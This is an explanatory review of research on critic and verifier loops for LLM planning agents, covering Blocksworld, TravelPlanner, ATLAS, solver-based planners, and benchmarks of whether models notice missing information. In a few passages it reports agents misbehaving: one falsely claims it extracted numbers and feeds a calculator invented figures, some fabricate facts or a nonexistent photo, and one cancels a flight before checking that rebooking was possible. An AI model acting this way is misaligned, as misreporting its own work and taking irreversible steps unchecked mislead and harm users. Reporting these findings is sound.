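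Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 72.9% to 88.8% on calendar scheduling and from 57.1% to 69.5% on planning a day of meetings across a city. The meeting task aimed to include as many friends as possible, but the critic checked only for clashes, so it would presumably have accepted a plan that left out a friend unnecessarily. On trips through several cities, Claude rose from 39.4% to 47.0% and GPT-4o from 3.4% to 40.0%. On full travel plans with flights, hotels, meals and a budget, Claude rose from 4.4% to 25.0%.

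Even with flawless criticism and every relevant fact in the prompt, Claude failed on three quarters of the travel-planning requests. Of 200 requests for the hardest trips, which covered ten cities, it solved 8 alone and 15 with the critics. A critic can stop a bad plan from reaching the user, but the loop succeeds only if the planner eventually writes a good one. These results are from 2024 models, and planners have improved greatly since then.

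### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new problems from eight planning domains. The models had no tools and no critic, and the validator VAL checked their answers. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planner in the comparison.

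The puzzles were also far harder than the ones in the critic experiments. The standard Blocksworld test, PlanBench, has at most five blocks and needs at most 16 steps. The new set included problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of its 45 Blocksworld problems. The model did much worse in some other domains, solving 15 of 45 problems in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini's total fell only to 231. GPT-4 had solved 4 of 100 tiny puzzles in Mystery Blocksworld, which also disguises the names.

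On the three-to-five-block puzzles, a critic can therefore no longer improve a current model's plans much. Part of the reason may be that the planner now checks its own plan before it answers. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro writes before giving a plan, and found evidence that it simulates the moves one after another. The three-step instruction made Gemini 1.5 Pro do essentially the same thing as a critic, after the plan was written.

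Gemini 3 Pro still made mistakes on a series of problems that involved retrieving and stacking 4 to 220 blocks. From a prompt with a single example, it produced the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks. But it failed intermittently as the problems grew, and only about 58% of its plans across the series were valid. Such unpredictable failures are a good reason to check every plan. Neither study ran a critic loop, so their results don't show how many of the failures a language-model critic would catch. To review a 1,000-step plan, such a critic would have to track the state correctly through all 1,000 steps. VAL does this reliably, so a program is the better critic wherever a formal description exists.

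### Plans that no program can check

Most requests to an agent don't come with a formal description. Sun and colleagues' Agent Planning Benchmark includes many requests like this, such as auditing a restaurant bill from photos or researching a report. Except in the deliberately unsolvable cases, the model can fulfil the request with the tools listed in the prompt. In one type of task, it writes the whole plan in advance as a list of tool calls with reasons. In another, it sees a partly completed run, including what the tools returned, and chooses the next step. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then compares the answer with a reference solution, though it is supposed to accept other valid approaches.

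To test criticism, the researchers had six open-weight models answer, receive one review and answer again. The reviewer was either the model itself or Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model. In half the runs, the review prompt contained a checklist of six errors: misunderstanding the goal, leaving the task incomplete, violating a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and inventing facts or tools. Averaged over the six models, the scores changed as follows:

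| Reviewer | Checklist | Whole plans | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | No | +3.4 points | −7.9 points |
| The model itself | Yes | +21.7 points | −5.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | +14.8 points | +3.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | +30.8 points | +4.7 points |

Claude with the checklist gave the best results on whole plans for every model. The largest gain was for InternVL3.5-241B, which went from 22% to 60%. On next steps, it added between 0.7 and 9.3 points. All the scores are multiples of 1/150, so each test probably had 150 cases. At that size, a change of two or three points for a single model could easily be noise. Self-review without the checklist made five of the six models worse by at least six points, which is less likely to be noise.

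On whole plans, adding the checklist to self-review helped more than replacing the reviewer with Claude. This fits the Blocksworld ablations, where telling the critic how to check mattered more than telling it to be careful. But the judge marked the answers on the same six categories, so the checklist also gave the models the grading criteria. Some of the gain may not carry over to a user with different priorities.

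Claude's advantage as a reviewer should be read with similar caution, because Claude was also a better planner than the six models. Working alone, it got 64% of the benchmark's whole plans right, against their 8% to 23%. The review prompt asked it to suggest corrections, so the weaker models were getting planning help as well as criticism. Claude had also written the reference solutions, although it didn't see them when reviewing.

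Why would a second look make the next step worse? One reason is that there were fewer mistakes to fix. Let p be the share of answers that were right before the review, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in score = (1 − p) × f − p × b

Before review, InternVL3.5-241B got 22% of whole plans right. If a review spoils a tenth of the right plans, it has to fix only about 3% of the wrong ones to break even. The model got 79% of next steps right before review, so a review that spoiled a tenth of those would have to fix 38% of the wrong ones. This arithmetic also suggests that stronger planners have less to gain from review. GPT-5, which wasn't part of this experiment, got 74.5% of whole plans right without any review.

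Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a review spoiled an answer. An agent comparing old predictions about AI had collected phrases such as "5-15 years" and correctly proposed running a tool to convert them into numbers. The review suggested saving time by taking the midpoints and going straight to the calculation. The agent did so, stating that it had already extracted the numbers, and passed the calculator figures that appeared nowhere in its context. The review prompt had included an explicit warning against correcting valid steps.

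### A critic with the answer key

Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans help agents do better at tasks. They used 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a test of conversational tool use, and 200 from τ²-bench, where an agent helps a user and both can act on the same system. Each agent worked once without a plan, once with its first plan, and once with that plan revised after a single critique from Gemini 3 Pro. ToolSandbox scores measure how closely a run matches the required course of events, out of 100, and τ²-bench scores are average rewards.

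| Benchmark | Agent | No plan | First plan | Revised plan | Plans judged correct, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5% → 84.5% |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5% → 88.0% |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5% → 92.0% |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0% → 65.5% |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5% → 62.5% |
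| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0% → 83.5% |

The revised plan did better than the first plan in all six comparisons, but execution improved much less than the judged quality of the plans. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, the share of plans judged correct nearly doubled, while the average reward rose by 0.07. Some of this difference is expected, because an agent can carry out a good plan badly or succeed despite a flawed one. Gemini 3 Pro was also both the critic and the benchmark's main judge, so the plan scores may partly reflect how well the agents responded to its objections.

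The critic also had information it wouldn't have in ordinary use. According to the paper's appendix, it compared each plan with hidden reference material. For ToolSandbox, the material specified the state of the environment and the milestones that a correct run must reach. For τ²-bench, it included a valid sequence of actions and the criteria for success.

The researchers told the critic not to reveal actions, tool arguments or solution steps, and the agent received only a grade, a list of error types and an explanation of the faults. This prevents the critic from copying the answer into its feedback, but a critic that knows the answer can still point to the right fault. For instance, if the critic objects that the plan never confirms the customer's identity, the agent learns what to add without being given the name of a tool.

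The researchers didn't run the critic without the reference material, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain depended on it. A separate test of Gemini 3 Pro as a judge gives some indication. On 720 answers that the researchers had marked by hand, it agreed with them 92.2% of the time when it had a reference solution and 80.8% when it didn't. Without the reference, the share of its approved answers that were wrong rose from about 10% to 21%. A critic in a working agent has to judge plans without an answer key, so its gains would probably be smaller than those on ToolSandbox and τ²-bench.

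## How can a loop tell a planner error from missing information?

A critic with all the relevant facts only has to decide whether a plan is good. When an agent does its own searching, a bad plan also raises the question of whether to revise the plan or look for more options. In the hotel example, the planner submits the same $800 plan in case A, where the search missed the $190 hotel, and in case B, where the search found it. "Over budget by $100" is accurate feedback in both cases, but it doesn't show which of the two the agent should do.

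To tell a planner error from missing information, the critic has to check whether any combination of the options already found would work. Choi and colleagues built this check into ATLAS, their travel-planning system.

### Could any plan work?

ATLAS treats trip planning as a constraint satisfaction problem. The variables are the decisions to make, such as the hotel for the first night, and each variable's domain is its set of options. A constraint specifies which combinations of options are allowed for some of the variables. A plan picks one option for every variable, and the problem is satisfiable if at least one plan meets all the constraints.

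In a textbook problem, the domains are fixed from the start. In ATLAS they contain whatever the agent's searches have returned, so a problem that is unsatisfiable now may become satisfiable after another search. Case A looks like this:

```
variables:   flight, hotel
domains:     flight in {300}
             hotel  in {250, 280}
constraint:  flight + 2 × hotel ≤ 700
```

The two possible plans cost $800 and $860, and both break the constraint. Case B adds the $190 hotel to the domain, which creates a third plan at $680 and makes the problem satisfiable. In case C, no cheaper hotel exists, so the problem stays unsatisfiable however often the agent searches.

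A critic can reject a plan for one broken constraint, but to call the constraints unsatisfiable, it must rule out every possible plan. With five hotels, and twenty restaurants for six meals, there are 5 × 20⁶ = 320 million combinations. Some constraints allow a shortcut. For a budget, the critic can just check whether the cheapest options together exceed it. This stops working when constraints interact, for example when the cheapest hotel doesn't accept children and the next cheapest has a three-night minimum.

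### Two ways out of a failed review

ATLAS divides the work among five language-model roles. The Search Agent collects the options, and the Constraint Manager lists the constraints, including the unwritten ones. The Planner writes a plan, and the Checker reviews it. The Search Advisor lists the searches to run next, but only after planning has failed.

In outline, the algorithm for a single request is:

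```
options = Search(request)
for l = 1 to L:
    constraints = Constrain(request, options)
    history     = empty
    for k = 1 to K:
        plan              = Plan(options, constraints, history)
        verdict, feedback = Check(request, options, constraints, plan)
        history           = history + plan + feedback
        if verdict is "valid": return plan
        if verdict is "unsat": leave the inner loop
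    advice  = SearchAdvise(request, options, constraints, history)
    options = Search(request, advice)
```

The inner loop is an ordinary critic loop that returns an "invalid" plan to the Planner with a list of the constraints it broke. The added outer loop ends the drafting and starts another search when the verdict is "unsat". The main experiments used K = 3 and L = 10.

If the Checker judges correctly, the two hotel cases go as follows:

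| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels found | $250, $280 | $190, $250, $280 |
| First plan | $800 | $800 |
| Verdict | Unsat: no hotel found fits the budget | Invalid: $100 over budget |
| Next step | The Search Advisor asks for hotels at $200 or less, and the search finds one at $190 | The Planner revises |
| Second plan | $680, valid | $680, valid |

In case B, the Planner has to find the cheaper hotel by itself, because the Checker's prompt forbids it to suggest improvements. In case A, the Planner starts again with an empty history, so the failed $800 draft is no longer in its prompt when the new hotel data arrives.

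A run that Choi and colleagues print in full includes both verdicts. Five people want to travel from Charlotte to Hilton Head and back. The first search finds a driving route to Hilton Head but no transport home. The Planner has the group drive both ways, and the Checker returns "unsatisfiable" because every detail of a plan must come from the search results, and the drive home does not. The Search Advisor then asks for flights in both directions.

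With the flights available, the Planner again has the group drive both ways. The plan has the same fault as before, but this time the Checker labels it "invalid". The Checker is right to distinguish the two cases, because the Planner could now have chosen a flight home. In the next plan, the group drives out and flies back, which the Checker rejects because the car would stay in Hilton Head. On the third and last attempt allowed, the group flies both ways and the plan passes.

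Whether information counts as missing also depends on the critic's rules for evidence. Most people would assume that a road from Charlotte to Hilton Head also leads back. In a similar run from Pittsburgh to Baltimore, the Constraint Manager did assume this and gave the round trip by car as $40, twice the one-way cost. The Checker still reported the return drive as missing because its prompt set a strict rule for evidence. A critic allowed to infer more might not have reported a gap.

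### What another search adds

Choi and colleagues tested ATLAS on TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark that Gundawar and colleagues also used. Each task is a request for a three-, five- or seven-day trip, and the agent searches a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint that the benchmark checks.

Early results gave a rough idea of why plans failed. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 passed 0.6% of the 180 validation tasks when it had to search for the information and 4.4% when the prompt supplied it. Missing information can't have been the main obstacle for GPT-4, because it still failed almost every task when given the information. Infeasible tasks can explain few of the failures, because the best version of the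 paper's own system found valid plans for 98.9% of the same tasks.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, Choi and colleagues varied the number of reviews and then the number of extra searches:

| Reviews per search, at most | Extra searches, at most | Pass rate | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.8% | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 29.4% | 53 |
| 3 | 0 | 31.1% | 56 |
| 5 | 0 | 32.2% | 58 |
| 3 | 1 | 40.6% | 73 |
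| 3 | 3 | 42.8% | 77 |
| 3 | 5 | 44.4% | 80 |

(The numbers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 20.6% for the version without reviews, apparently from a different run. That is a gap of five tasks, so small differences in the table may be noise.)

The first review helped a lot, but the next four together added only five solved tasks. Allowing one extra search then added 17. These results are consistent with the first review catching the mistakes the planner could fix and many of the remaining failures being like case A.

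An extra search gives the Planner new options, but it also has the Constraint Manager rewrite its list and allows the Planner up to three more attempts with an empty history. Stechly and colleagues found that fresh attempts can help without any new facts, and Cheng and colleagues found that removing failed drafts from the prompt can help too. The renewed-search experiment didn't include a version that cleared the history and tried again without searching, so its 13-point gain is an upper estimate of how much the missing information helped.

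Listing the constraints mattered about as much as searching again. Without the Constraint Manager, the pass rate fell from 44.4% to 30.0%. The list was especially useful for rules that were easy to miss in the search results, such as a hotel's minimum stay. The version with no reviews or extra searches produced 33 plans that broke a minimum stay, while the full system produced 4.

A loop that treats every failure as a planner error did much worse than ATLAS. Choi and colleagues gave Reflexion, the 2023 method in which an agent writes down lessons from failed attempts, the results of a single round of searching. Reflexion passed 22.2% of the validation tasks, compared with 20.6% for an agent that searched and planned without it. On the 1,000 test tasks, Reflexion passed 22.7% and ATLAS passed 35.0%.

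Later systems have overtaken ATLAS on this benchmark. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports 52.65% on the test tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by splitting the planning among several agents and training them. This suggests that a better planner could have avoided many of ATLAS's remaining failures, although training can also teach a model patterns specific to a benchmark. Travel planning is still far from solved. On *TREK* (2026), a newer benchmark, GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks.

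### How far to trust "unsat"

The Checker's "unsat" verdict is a language model's opinion, and ATLAS doesn't go through the combinations of options to confirm it. The Checker's prompt allows this verdict if the search results lack something the plan needs or if the plan repeats "the same failure type as previous planning attempts". Under the second condition, a planner that picks the $250 hotel twice in case B would get an "unsat" verdict even though the $190 hotel is in the results.

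Similarly, the algorithm moves on to another search after K failed plans, even if the Checker labeled every one of them "invalid". In both cases, a persistent planner error leads to another search, just as missing information does.

There is some logic to this, because repeated failure is evidence that no valid plan is available. How strong the evidence is depends on the planner. Let m be the probability, before any attempt, that the options contain no valid plan. Let q be the chance that the planner finds a valid plan on a given attempt if there is one. If the attempts are independent and the critic makes no mistakes, then after K failures

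P(no valid plan in the options) = m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − q)^K)

Treating K failed attempts as a sign of missing information makes more sense for a strong planner than for a weak one. Suppose the probability that information is missing starts at m = 0.3, and that every attempt fails when it is missing. If the planner succeeds half the time when it has the information, three failures raise that probability to 77%. If it succeeds only a fifth of the time, they raise it to 46%, so a planner error is still the more likely explanation. Real attempts are weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because planners tend to repeat themselves and the attempts aren't independent.

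The Search Advisor provides a second check on whether information is missing. Its prompt allows it to conclude that the information is complete and return the task to the Planner, because the failures may come from the Planner's "limitations in utilizing existing information". In case B, it could identify the $190 hotel and decline to search. But its test is looser than the Checker's, since its prompt requires only one suitable result on a topic. It might therefore accept a good flight and a good hotel that are too expensive together.

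Choi and colleagues don't measure how often either diagnosis is right, but they count the reviews in each run and find that most runs finish within 15 of the 33 possible. They take this as a sign that ATLAS detects unsatisfiable cases and moves on to the next search. But ATLAS would also move on early if its Checker returned "unsat" at random. The higher pass rate is better but indirect evidence. A wrong verdict usually wastes some effort without ending the run, so ATLAS could do well with a fairly inaccurate Checker.

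### When a constraint is missing

A planner can be missing constraints as well as options. TravelPlanner doesn't let a traveller eat at the same restaurant twice or combine flights with driving their own car, but its requests mention neither rule. Many of the plans that ATLAS still got wrong broke one of these rules.

When the researchers gave both rules to the Constraint Manager, the pass rate rose from 44.4% to 59.4%, or 27 more tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. These failures came from missing information, though they had looked like planner errors. The planner had no way of knowing the rules, because no search of the database would have turned them up.

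The three verdicts don't cover missing constraints. If the Checker lacks a rule, it accepts a plan that breaks that rule, and the loop stops. Unlike an "unsat" verdict, which shows that something is wrong, a missing constraint gives no signal until someone who knows the rule sees the plan.

In a further experiment, someone did. Choi and colleagues replaced the database with live Google searches and told the agents after each of the first two rounds which constraints their plans had broken. The pass rates were:

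| System | First plan | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent without separate roles | 3.9% | 17.2% | 27.2% |
| Search and planning, without ATLAS's reviews or renewed searches | 21.1% | 51.7% | 58.9% |
| ATLAS | 26.1% | 69.4% | 83.9% |

ATLAS had only a small lead on the first plan. The researchers attribute this to the web offering so many hotels and restaurants that the first search usually finds something suitable, whereas the benchmark's database is sparse. Most of the improvement came after the feedback, which often stated rules the agents hadn't been given.

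One traveller wanted to fly from Kona, in Hawaii, and visit three Californian cities. The first plan was to fly to Los Angeles, drive between the cities and fly home. From the feedback, the agent learned that it couldn't mix flights and driving. It now knew the rule but was missing another kind of information, the flights between the cities. The Search Advisor asked for them, and the next plan used them. A loop with only a search tool couldn't have learned the rule.

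### What a solver can prove

Choi and colleagues suggest, as future work, replacing the Checker's opinion with a proof from a formal solver. Hao and colleagues had already built a travel planner around such a solver. In their system, a language model turns the request into a list of steps and then into code that collects the options and states the constraints. An SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, then searches for a plan. The solver is sound and also complete, meaning it will find a plan if one exists and it has enough time.

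The system passed 93.3% of TravelPlanner's validation tasks and 93.9% of the test tasks with Claude 3 Opus, a much older model than the one ATLAS used to score 44.4%. These scores aren't directly comparable with ATLAS's. Choi and colleagues object that a solver needs to know the benchmark's constraints in advance, whereas ATLAS had to discover them. The effect of two unstated rules on ATLAS's score suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

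When no plan exists, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of conditions that can't all be true together. For case A, the core would contain four conditions:

```
flight = 300                      (from the search)
hotel is 250 or 280               (from the search)
nights = 2                        (from the user)
flight + nights × hotel ≤ 700     (from the user)
```

Dropping any one of them makes a plan possible. The agent could look for a flight at $200 or less or a hotel at $200 or less, or the user could stay for one night or spend $800. The core narrows the repairs to these four, and the arithmetic gives the price limit for the next search, but the core gives no reason to prefer one repair over another. In case C the solver would return the same core, because the proof covers only the listed hotels.

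The labels on the right are still useful because they help show whether more searching could make the task feasible. If every condition in a core comes from the user, no search can help. For example, a two-night trip that leaves on Friday and returns on Saturday is infeasible however many hotels there are, and a solver can prove this. When a condition in the core comes from a search, the proof establishes infeasibility only if the search was exhaustive, as it can be with TravelPlanner's database.

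As with the critics in LLM-Modulo, the result depends on how accurately the language model translates the problem. With Mistral Large writing the code, Hao and colleagues' system delivered no plan for 28% of the validation tasks, although nearly all of them have solutions. The solver can also run out of time, as it did on 1.3% of the tasks under a 30-minute limit, and a timeout does not show whether a task has a solution.

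Hao and colleagues tested how well a language model could use the core to repair impossible requests. They wrote 39 requests for international trips that couldn't be met as stated, most of them for more than one reason, and modified 12 TravelPlanner requests in the same way. The model read the reason for the failure, optionally looked up more information, and suggested a change. Simulated users accepted the change or refused it, for instance because they wouldn't raise the budget.

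Within ten rounds, the system reached a feasible plan in 78.6% of cases on the international trips and 85.0% on the modified requests. When the model knew that the request was impossible but didn't see the core, the rates fell to 63.7% and 80.0%. The core helped on the first set, but the second had only 12 requests, so a five-point difference there is weak evidence. Without a solver, the rates were about 25% on both sets. That comparison exaggerates the solver's value, because the version without a solver had to make all its suggestions at once.

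### Other ways to route a failure

In 2026, several groups built systems that diagnose a failure before choosing a repair. The closest to ATLAS in spirit is for answering questions from documents, which is a simpler task than planning. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, take a run that ended in a wrong answer and have a model judge whether the documents it had retrieved were sufficient. They also split missing information into two types according to how the gap arose:

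| Were the documents sufficient? | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Reasoning error | Reason again from the first faulty step, without searching |
| No, although the query was sound | Retriever error | Reword the query and fetch more documents |
| No, because the query was misdirected | Search error | Plan the remaining searches afresh |

In the hotel example, the agent might have searched for the right town and dates and still missed the $190 hotel, or it might have searched for the wrong dates. ATLAS would label both cases "unsat". Distinguishing them is useful because a bad query is the agent's mistake, and if it came from faulty reasoning, the next query may be wrong too.

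With Qwen3-8B, the method repaired between 19.8% and 22.5% of failed runs, depending on the type of agent, while running the agent again repaired between 9.8% and 16.6%. Part of the advantage may come from a fourth category, for answers that were right but in the wrong format, which the system just rewrites. Every run in the test was already known to be wrong, whereas a working agent would also have to detect the failure. About four in five failures remained unrepaired even after diagnosis.

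Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, cover a wider range of faults. Their system can retry a tool that timed out, repair a malformed tool call, refresh outdated search results, write a new plan or escalate the problem. On 100 tasks with deliberately introduced faults, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, against 93.8% for a system that always replanned. The gap was slightly larger, at 94.0% against 88.2%, when each system had only one chance to recover, because choosing the right repair matters more without a second attempt. But the researchers chose the faults themselves, and a timeout is much easier to recognise than an overlooked hotel. They also acknowledge that their system may infer the wrong cause of a failure.

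The critic in *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) judges whether an agent's current subgoal still serves the overall task and whether the agent is ready to pursue it. If the subgoal no longer serves the task, the agent returns to the goal above it. If the subgoal does serve the task but the agent isn't ready, the critic identifies what is missing and the agent deals with that first. For example, if an agent tried to book a hotel before it knew the travel dates, the critic would identify the dates as missing, and finding them out would become the next subgoal.

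When the critic can't name a usable prerequisite, the system treats the path as wrong and backtracks. When ATLAS's planner runs out of attempts, ATLAS instead treats information as missing and searches again. Neither default is right in general. Searching again makes sense if the planner is strong and the first search covered little, while backtracking makes sense if the agent has already searched all the likely places.

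The form of an agent's failure report can also limit the repair. In *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a failing agent can only pick a reason from a fixed list, and each reason comes with a set of permitted repairs. This stops a malicious agent from slipping instructions to the planner, but it also prevents an honest one from explaining in its own words which fact it needs.

None of these systems deals with a user who doesn't yet know what they would accept. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, adapted 88 TravelPlanner requests so that each ruled out plans the user would have liked. For example, a user might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but happily accept 3.3 if the meals were cheap. Every request could be met as written, so a critic would have had no reason to return "unsat". When the researchers added the hidden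 trade-off to the request, a planner found an acceptable plan in 55% of cases, up from 12%.

The users were simulated, though 20 human participants mostly made the same choices. Agents that could consult these users before planning recovered only part of the benefit. They tended to ask about preferences, which users often can't state until they see some options. With the same number of exchanges, showing concrete plans produced better revisions than asking questions. For the traveller with $700, the agent would present the two-night trip at $800 next to the one-night trip at $550, instead of asking whether the budget is flexible.

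## Do models notice when information is missing?

A planner or critic can report missing information only if it notices the gap. Otherwise, it may fill the gap with a plausible guess, and the loop continues as if the information had been provided.

### Contradictions and gaps

The 400 unsolvable tasks in Sun and colleagues' Agent Planning Benchmark test this directly, because the right response to every one of them is to refuse. The researchers took 100 solvable tasks and made each unsolvable in four ways:

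- **Contradictory constraints:** the request requires something that cannot happen, such as a check by a tool that is offline.
- **Missing information:** the request depends on a fact the agent has no access to, such as an email address the user gave in a phone call.
- **Missing tools:** the researchers removed the tools for a necessary step and had the request forbid doing that step without them.
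- **Missing images:** the researchers deleted the attached pictures and left the request unchanged.

The models refused at these rates:

| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Missing tools | Missing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |
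| Average of all 12 models | 72% | 33% | 36% | 47% |

All 12 models refused contradictory requests more often than requests with missing information. Both halves of a contradiction are in the text, so a model has the information it needs to detect the conflict. To detect a missing fact, a model has to work out what the plan requires and then check whether the context contains it.

The task design probably widened the difference. The language model that wrote the contradictions had instructions to state explicitly that the task couldn't be completed without the unavailable tool. In one request, the user mentions that the required service is having "a critical outage". For missing information, the instructions were to make the user sound as if they had forgotten that the agent didn't know the fact. Models might overlook a subtler contradiction, such as a two-night trip that leaves on Friday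 and returns on Saturday, as often as they overlook missing information.

The missing-information requests still contain a clue, since mentioning a phone call suggests that the agent wasn't on it. Case A of the hotel example has no such clue, so models may notice that kind of gap even less often.

Noticing missing information also seems to involve more than one skill. GPT-5 was much better at noticing missing images than missing facts, while the reverse was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for a home lighting audit, one model in the study wrote a plan that began by describing a bedroom photo, although there was no photo.

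In the missing-information tasks, the judge accepted refusals and clarifying questions but failed guesses, generic plans and placeholders, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model made something up. One failed plan had placeholders for a private image and a negotiated discount rate. A placeholder is less dangerous than an invented rate because readers can see what is missing.

A model that refused everything would score 100% on these tasks, but there is some evidence that the models weren't just reluctant to act. In 300 other cases from the benchmark, a tool broke but a substitute was available, and no model refused more than 2% of the time.

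*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and should refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change. The change might remove a necessary detail, add a conflicting constraint or make a tool fail partway through. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%.

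Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it handled only 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Thirteen models scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks was largely independent of skill at recognising when to stop, so a model that plans better won't necessarily be better at noticing when it can't plan.

Some agents also noticed the problem too late. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure might cancel the flight before discovering that no such seat was available. It would report the problem accurately, but the user would be left without a flight.

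### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

In 2024, Joren and colleagues found that every model they tested often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. A result like this could mean that the models didn't notice the gap, or that they noticed it and answered regardless. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) separates the two by checking whether a model's written reasoning mentions the missing condition. The overall rate of abstaining is then

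P(abstain) = P(notice the gap) × P(abstain, given that it noticed)

This assumes that a model that abstains has noticed that information is missing. To check, five annotators read 200 responses in which a model had abstained, and found that the model had identified the missing condition in all 200.

A refusal rate of 40%, like GPT-5's on missing information, could come from a model that notices half the gaps and acts on 80% of those, or from one that notices 80% and acts on half of those. A critic could help the second model much more easily, because that model already mentions in its reasoning what is missing. A critic that can read the reasoning would only have to act on it.

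Current models sometimes notice that information is missing but answer anyway. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised that a user's question broke off partway, assumed the rest and answered confidently. The researchers caution that some such cases are borderline, since a clinician might accept conditional advice with suitable warnings.

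Whether a model notices missing information also depends on its prompt. According to *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), models can detect faulty questions when told to look for faults, but often fail to when told only to answer. Since a planner is prompted to produce a plan, this is a reason to have a critic check whether the information is sufficient for one.

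A one-sentence instruction to answer only from the supplied material can greatly reduce unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Without the instruction, the unsupported-claim rate was 71% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. With it, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. This was a pilot with 30 cases and two small models, and the gaps were probably easy to find because the material was short.

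A strict rule like this has a cost in planning, as when ATLAS's Checker reported the drive home as missing.

Refusing is also not the only alternative to making something up. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts responses to a missing premise into five types. Suppose a search returns a hotel with no price. The agent could:

- silently invent a price of $190
- state that it is assuming $190
- decline to make a plan
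- give a conditional answer, such as booking the hotel if it costs $200 a night or less
- ask for the price.

The researchers prefer the last two to a generic refusal. A conditional answer is particularly useful in a loop with a search tool, because it shows what to look up next.

### When a made-up fact fills the gap

If the planner invents the price without saying so, the critic receives a plan with no visible gap. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives some reason to think the critic would miss the problem. The researchers added unsupported premises to school maths problems. Only some of these premises supplied a value that the model could use in its calculation.

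In one example, a model given a useless premise pointed out that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise supplied a usable amount, the same model did the calculation without questioning where the amount came from. Both versions lacked the same information, but the model flagged the gap only when it couldn't produce an answer.

The models weren't necessarily wrong to accept the premise, since it came from the person asking and no instruction told them to reject unsupported claims. A critic, however, may be checking a number that the planner invented. If the plan lists a made-up hotel at $190, adding up the prices will still confirm that the trip costs $680. To discover that the hotel doesn't exist, the critic has to trace the price back to the search results, as ATLAS's strict rule for evidence would require.

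### Missing or overlooked?

An agent that reports a missing fact may be wrong, since the fact may have appeared twenty steps earlier. Bi and colleagues' system, AgentScope, tests for this mistake when diagnosing failed runs. It first turns the trace into a graph and labels each step with its purpose, its action and any sign of missing information. It then checks the graph for ten types of failure and selects the one that best explains the outcome.

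When the agent's output describes a fact as missing, for example with the phrase "cannot be determined", a language model searches the earlier parts of the trace for that fact. The diagnosis is "context miss" if the fact is there and "insufficient context" if it isn't.

The benchmark results above suggest that agents often make no such claim. AgentScope's definitions then lead to other labels:

| What the agent does | Is a $190 hotel in the earlier results? | Likely diagnosis |
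|---|---|---|
| Says it can't find an affordable hotel | No | Insufficient context |
| Says it can't find an affordable hotel | Yes | Context miss |
| Invents a hotel at $190 | No | Wrong context |
| Submits the $800 plan without comment | Yes or no | Instruction unfollowing |

"Wrong context" covers fabricated information, and "instruction unfollowing" covers results that break an instruction, such as a budget limit. In the last row, AgentScope would probably give cases A and B the same label, although they need different repairs. The labels describe how the agent behaved, and its behavior doesn't always show what it lacked.

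The definition of "context miss" blurs the distinction further because it also includes firm conclusions that the agent reached without citing evidence, whether or not the evidence was available. An agent could therefore get this label even if it hadn't overlooked anything.

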